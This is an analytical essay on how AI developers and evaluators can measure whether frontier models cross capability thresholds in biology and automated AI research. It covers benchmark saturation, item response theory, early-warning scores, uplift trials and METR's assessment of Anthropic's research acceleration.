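For the first biology threshold, this is largely right. The safeguards have real drawbacks, but they are bearable. Anthropic accepts that its filters block some harmless requests. According to IntuitionLabs, Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, can pass a declined biology question to the less capable Opus 5, so the user can still get an answer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations doing biomedical research to apply for the less restricted version. Anthropic also has to make this decision only once, since the safeguards stay on for stronger models.

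Anthropic writes that it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold if the safeguards are already in place. That is a sensible use of effort for the first threshold, but a developer that measures less carefully at that stage has a poorer record from which to forecast when its models will cross the next one.

A developer that acts early could also apply the next threshold's safeguards much sooner than needed. Suppose the first threshold is at 3 logits of ability, the next is at 6, and models gain one logit every six months. A new model solves all 50 tasks in a suite with a difficulty of 0, so its ability is probably at least 2.8. If the developer applies the first set of safeguards now, it is at most about five weeks early. If it also applies the second set now, it could be 19 months early. Waiting is still risky, because a model already past 6 could also solve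 all 50 tasks.

OpenAI applied the cautious rule at a higher threshold when it paused some internal work with Astra, and confirmation came within four weeks. A company can tolerate a month of such disruption, but would find it much harder to tolerate 19 months of it because of a test that can't show whether the threshold is near.

Anthropic found that neither Mythos 5 nor Mythos 5.1 had crossed the CB-2 threshold, but it still gave both models more extensive biology safeguards than its weaker models. gentic.news argues that final thresholds have a structural flaw that biases companies towards a verdict of "not crossed". Anthropic's own decisions give this some support, since it let doubt count as a crossing at CB-1 but found no crossing at CB-2 while admitting some uncertainty. The extra safeguards make the verdict less important, provided they are strong enough for a model that turns out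 to be over the threshold. How strong they need to be depends on how far over it the model is, which a saturated test can't measure.

Early safeguards are harder to define for automated AI research. Filters and refusals protect against outsiders who misuse a model, but this threshold is largely about the company using the model for its own research. Acting early could therefore mean holding back that research, and a company will want better evidence than a survey before doing so.

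## Ways to keep a threshold inside a test's informative range

A suite gives the most information about a model that solves half of its tasks, so the most direct remedy is to build a suite on which a model exactly at the capability threshold would score about 50%. If models gain one logit every six months, as in the earlier examples, their scores on this suite rise from 10% to 50% in about 13 months and from 50% to 90% in another 13. The developer can therefore track its models as they approach the threshold and measure how far past it they are after they cross it.

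To build such a suite, a tester needs people whose ability is at the threshold. If the threshold is expert-level skill, the tester can use experts and keep the tasks that about half of them fail. A higher threshold, such as Anthropic's CB-2, which concerns replacing world-leading specialists, requires harder tasks. If world-leading specialists score 50% on those tasks and are two logits better than ordinary specialists, ordinary specialists will score about 12%, so most of the people available to write and review the tasks would fail most of them.

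### Checking answers that most experts get wrong

Reviewers usually keep only questions on which experts agree, and this removes many of the tasks this kind of suite needs. Testers can instead check answers by computer or laboratory measurement, or they can start from a known answer, for instance by hiding a flaw in a large program and asking models to find it. Hiding the flaw better makes the task harder without making the answer less certain, although artificial flaws may not resemble natural ones.

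In fields where knowledge is divided among specialists, such as virology, one specialist can write a question that most of the others cannot answer, and a second specialist in the same niche can check it.

Combining several easy tasks and giving credit only for solving all of them is a poor substitute for using harder tasks. If an expert solves each of five independent tasks 87% of the time, the expert solves all five 50% of the time. Combining the tasks moves the expert's score to the middle of the scale but loses information. Under the logistic model, the five tasks give 0.56 units of information when scored separately and only 0.42 when combined. Five separately scored tasks that were each hard enough for a 50% success rate would give 1.25. Combining tasks does make sense if the dangerous work consists of linked steps and the tester wants to know whether a model can link them.

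### What new tasks cost

If two specialists attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours, the baselines alone require at least 3,200 hours of work, or about a year and a half for one full-time person. Getting two successful times for each task takes about twice as many hours if half of the attempts fail. Kinniment and colleagues avoided much of this work for METR's longer tasks by estimating most of the human times.

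Setting a threshold score in percentage points takes less work, because failed attempts also count as data. With a hundred attempts, the tester can estimate the experts' success rate to within about five percentage points, which is 0.2 logits near 50%. If only two people attempt each task, though, the tester learns little about any individual task.

The suite may not stay centred for long either. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80% of its merged code* (2026) reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. That is a gain of 2.2 logits, a rate that would take the score past 90% in less than three more months. AISI needed five months just to build its Zero Energy network. A developer therefore has to start building the next suite while the current one still works well.

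Targeted design also doesn't establish where the threshold falls on the test's scale. Experts' scores can mark a threshold about replacing experts, but OpenAI's High threshold for biology is about helping novices, and testers can't measure beforehand whether a human test-taker has the ability to help a novice meaningfully. Tasks that are hard for people may also be easy for models, so even a careful human baseline may put the threshold in the wrong place.

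### Early-warning scores

An early-warning score is a lower score at which the developer starts preparing safeguards. The time it provides is

lead time = (ability at the threshold − ability at the early-warning score) ÷ rate of progress.

Suppose the threshold score is 95% on a suite of equally hard tasks, which corresponds to an ability of 2.94 logits, and the safeguards take nine months to build. If models gain one logit every six months, the developer needs a margin of 1.5 logits. The early-warning score is then 81%, which corresponds to an ability of 1.44 logits.

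If progress then speeds up by a factor of 1.95, as Ho and colleagues found it had in April 2024, the nine months shrink to 4.6. A cautious developer might plan for progress twice as fast and add a month for the gap between tests, which makes the margin 3.3 logits and lowers the early-warning score to 40%. If progress doesn't speed up after all, the alarm will go off about 20 months before the crossing, 11 months earlier than necessary. An early alarm does much less harm than restricting a model 11 months too soon, because it triggers only preparation and not the safeguards themselves.

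The early-warning score can also come from a separate, easier test. If the easier test is the harder one with some obstacles removed and nothing else changed, a model should pass it first. If the two tests are only loosely related, a model might do well on the harder one while still scoring modestly on the easier one, so the developer has to set the warning score lower.

Early-warning thresholds lose most of their value when people can't agree on whether a model has crossed them. METR thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI research, but Anthropic had described that threshold in words, so there was no agreed score for checking.

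### Dividing the tasks

A developer with a limited budget must decide how many tasks to put below the threshold to give warning, and how many to put at or above it to confirm a crossing. The detection model by Bova and colleagues helps with this choice. In its main illustration, danger runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and AI models gain one unit per time step. Sensitive tests spread evenly across the whole scale detect the crossing half a step late on average. Tests with a quarter of that sensitivity are 1.5 steps late and miss it altogether in just under 10% of cases.

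Bova and colleagues then reduce testing to almost nothing above level 6, as might happen if nobody had the resources to write the hardest tests. The sensitive tests now miss about 10% of crossings and the weaker ones about 40%. Testing thinly up to level 6 and heavily above it doesn't solve the problem, because the average delay grows by about one step and the developer badly underestimates its models all the way to the threshold. The crossing is therefore likely to come as a surprise.

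They recommend balancing tests close to the best current models against tests of more severe dangers. Their numbers are only illustrative, and their model assumes that tests never raise false alarms, but item response theory leads to similar advice. The table shows the standard error of the ability estimate, in logits, for three ways of setting the difficulties of 100 tasks, each with a slope of 1.

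| Difficulty of the 100 tasks | Model 3 logits below the threshold | Model at the threshold | Model 3 logits above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at the threshold | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Half at the threshold, half 3 logits below | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| A third at each of the three levels | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

Making half the tasks easier nearly halves the error 18 months before the crossing but slightly reduces precision at the crossing. It also makes models well past the threshold harder to measure. Spreading the tasks over all three levels keeps the error near 0.3 logits, or about two months of progress, across a range that models would take three years to cover. But someone exactly at the threshold would solve only 5% of the hardest third, so those tasks are the most expensive to write and check.

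### Reading how models solved easy tasks

A saturated suite still produces transcripts, the full records of what each model wrote and did. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, the October 2026 study that used an AI judge to compare correct solutions, tested whether transcripts can keep a saturated suite useful. It recreated saturation with old data, using models from one half-year as references for models from the next.

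For 16 new models, adding the judge's comparisons to the scores cut the mean squared error from 1.37 to 0.26, which reduced the typical error from about 1.2 units of ability to 0.5. If those units are comparable to the logits in the examples above, an error of 0.5 is about three months of progress and half the standard error from a score of 99% on 100 tasks.

The 5.3-fold figure probably overstates what a developer would gain, because the scores-only method ignored the trend in earlier results.

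Simpler ways of using the transcripts, such as measuring their length or having the judge grade solutions one at a time, did not reliably beat the scores. Pairwise comparison worked best in programming and hacking, where models take many steps and use tools. Its mean squared error was 0.14 in programming, compared with 2.14 for scores alone, and 0.26 in hacking, compared with 1.39. In science and mathematics, the improvement could have been due to chance.

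Hiding a model's reasoning from the judge made the error three to four times larger in programming, hacking and science, and companies often don't show that reasoning to outsiders. Even without it, the judge beat the scores-only method on all six closed models tested in programming, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. An outside tester could therefore still learn something from the judge, though a developer with full transcripts could learn more.

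The method made large errors on the first reasoning models, in early 2025. In mathematics, the judge's mean squared error was 0.24 for three new non-reasoning models and 6.20 for the five reasoning models, which it placed 2.1 to 3.0 logits too low. If models improve by one logit every six months, that is an underestimate of 12 to 18 months of progress. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts reduced the mean squared error only to 3.37, so the extra text wasn't the only cause.

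The judge seems to have failed because reasoning models solved problems in a different way, and nobody can know in advance whether the next model will do the same. Larger gains alone did not cause the failure, since the judge in the main experiment was about as accurate for models far above the references as for those just above them.

### Scores and problems without a maximum

Some tests have no highest score. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains an AI model. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. If Anthropic had recorded only whether each model achieved more than a twofold speed-up, both would have passed and their results would have looked the same.

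Hardware limits how fast a program can run, so scores on even this test will eventually level off. A developer must also decide what speed-up counts as dangerous. A speed-up of 52 times is impressive, but it doesn't show how close a model is to automating research, because most research isn't making one program faster.

Unsolved problems extend a test's range further, because their difficulty isn't limited to what people have already solved. If a computer can check the solution, the tester doesn't need an expert who already knows it. But each problem works properly only once, because a published solution can enter the training data of later models. Testers can partly address this by giving a new batch of problems to several models at the same time, which allows a fair comparison between those models but not with the next generation.

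Unsolved problems also make forecasting hard because nobody knows how difficult they are. Some may need only one clever step, while others may need a century of new theory. If a model solves two of ten problems, the tester learns that the model can do something no human has done, but can't tell how much more ability it would need to solve a third.

Researchers can instead count discoveries over time. In an August 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Rush examined public records of discoveries in hacking, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had sped up discovery. Such counts have no maximum, but they rise when people search harder as well as when models improve, as counts of software flaws did after Anthropic gave its partners access to Mythos Preview.

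### Trials with people

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly divide people into a group that may use the model and a group that may not, give both the same work, and compare the results. For thresholds about helping novices, this measures the capability much more directly than any set of questions, because a model that knows the answers but can't explain them to a beginner will do badly.

The trials need many people. Suppose 20% of novices complete a laboratory task with the internet alone, and 30% complete it with both the internet and the model. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers need about 290 people in each group. If each person works for 40 hours, the trial takes over 23,000 person-hours, about seven times as many as the baselines for the 50 long tasks.

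A trial is also slow enough that its result may describe an old model. A developer that releases a model every 26 days would release about seven during a six-month trial. If the trial counts successes, it also has a ceiling, because it can't distinguish between two models that both help almost everyone succeed. Researchers can avoid this by measuring how much time the model saves, but only if enough people finish the work without the model.

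A trial could be most valuable for placing a capability threshold on a suite's scale. Suppose trials find that a model scoring 40% on a suite gives novices no measurable help, while one scoring 60% clearly helps them. If help increases with the score, the threshold lies between those two scores, a range of 0.8 logits or about five months of progress. The developer could then track later models with the cheap suite and repeat the trial only occasionally, such as when a new kind of model appears.

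### METR's assessment at Anthropic

For automated AI research, investigators can try to directly measure the feared effect, faster AI progress. A single staff survey is a poor way to do this. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February survey and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". It recommended a larger sample, finer-grained answers and more "leading indicators" of progress. It also criticised Anthropic's argument for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

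METR later carried out a much deeper investigation. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

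METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the factor were 1.3 or 3. Its main calculation used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

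A speed-up factor has no maximum, but this one is calculated from benchmarks that have one. If the index measures differences in capability inaccurately near the top of its tests, it will also measure the rate of progress there inaccurately. Lewis objects that the index's equal steps are a convention. This objection applies fully here, because a doubled pace is meaningful only if the steps are comparable.

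Whether a threshold has been crossed also depends on the choice of measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". If output were measured in lines of code, it would already be well past a threshold of doubling.

METR then had to judge the cause, because Anthropic's threshold concerns acceleration due to AI. METR roughly guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up.

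Compute for research experiments is a separate matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become faster has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, and that accounting for this reduces AI's share to below half. One version of the argument uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to

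labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Under this formula, doubling labour alone raises the pace of progress by 46%, while doubling both labour and computing power doubles it. The calculation is reasonable, but it doesn't settle who is right. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers faster, one could fairly count the resulting speed-up as an effect of AI too. A threshold based on the cause of a speed-up needs a rule for such cases.

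Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping competitors. METR could share its highest-level conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. But METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one.

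The redactions especially affect forecasts. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, which outsiders would need to predict how long the speed-up can last. He adds that someone looking only at the public models could infer a single jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old pace, while the company's unreleased models suggest that the acceleration is continuing.

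Even with full access, the measurement was too imprecise to settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. In August, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, with a higher true figure considered plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the company has already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration, though this is a personal reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy.

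### Forecasting a crossing or only recognising it

A developer needs several measurements on the same scale before a crossing to forecast it, and must know where the threshold is on that scale, but can recognise a crossing with only good evidence about its current model.

| Remedy | Helps forecast a crossing | Helps recognise a crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Suite centred on the threshold | Yes, if the threshold is in the right place | Yes |
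| Early-warning score | Yes, but the lead time depends on the pace | No |
| Transcripts from a saturated suite | For models like earlier ones | Only roughly |
| Unsolved problems | Hardly at all | Yes, if solving one is the dangerous act |
| Uplift trials | Mainly by locating the threshold on a suite | Yes, but months late |
| Measured research speed-up | Somewhat, if the pace is changing steadily | Only if the factor is well away from the line |

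For biology, the best combination is probably a regularly run suite with tasks below, at and above the threshold, and an occasional trial to check how the suite's results relate to the capability and where the threshold lies. Hacking needs fewer trials because testers can let a model attack real software, but it needs new targets more often because models have been beating the existing ones so quickly.

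AI research has the opposite problem to biology. The threshold's location is known, because Anthropic defines part of the threshold as a doubling of the pace of progress, but estimates of that pace are imprecise. If the true factor were rising by 0.1 a month, METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would put the crossing anywhere from eight months ago to five months from now.
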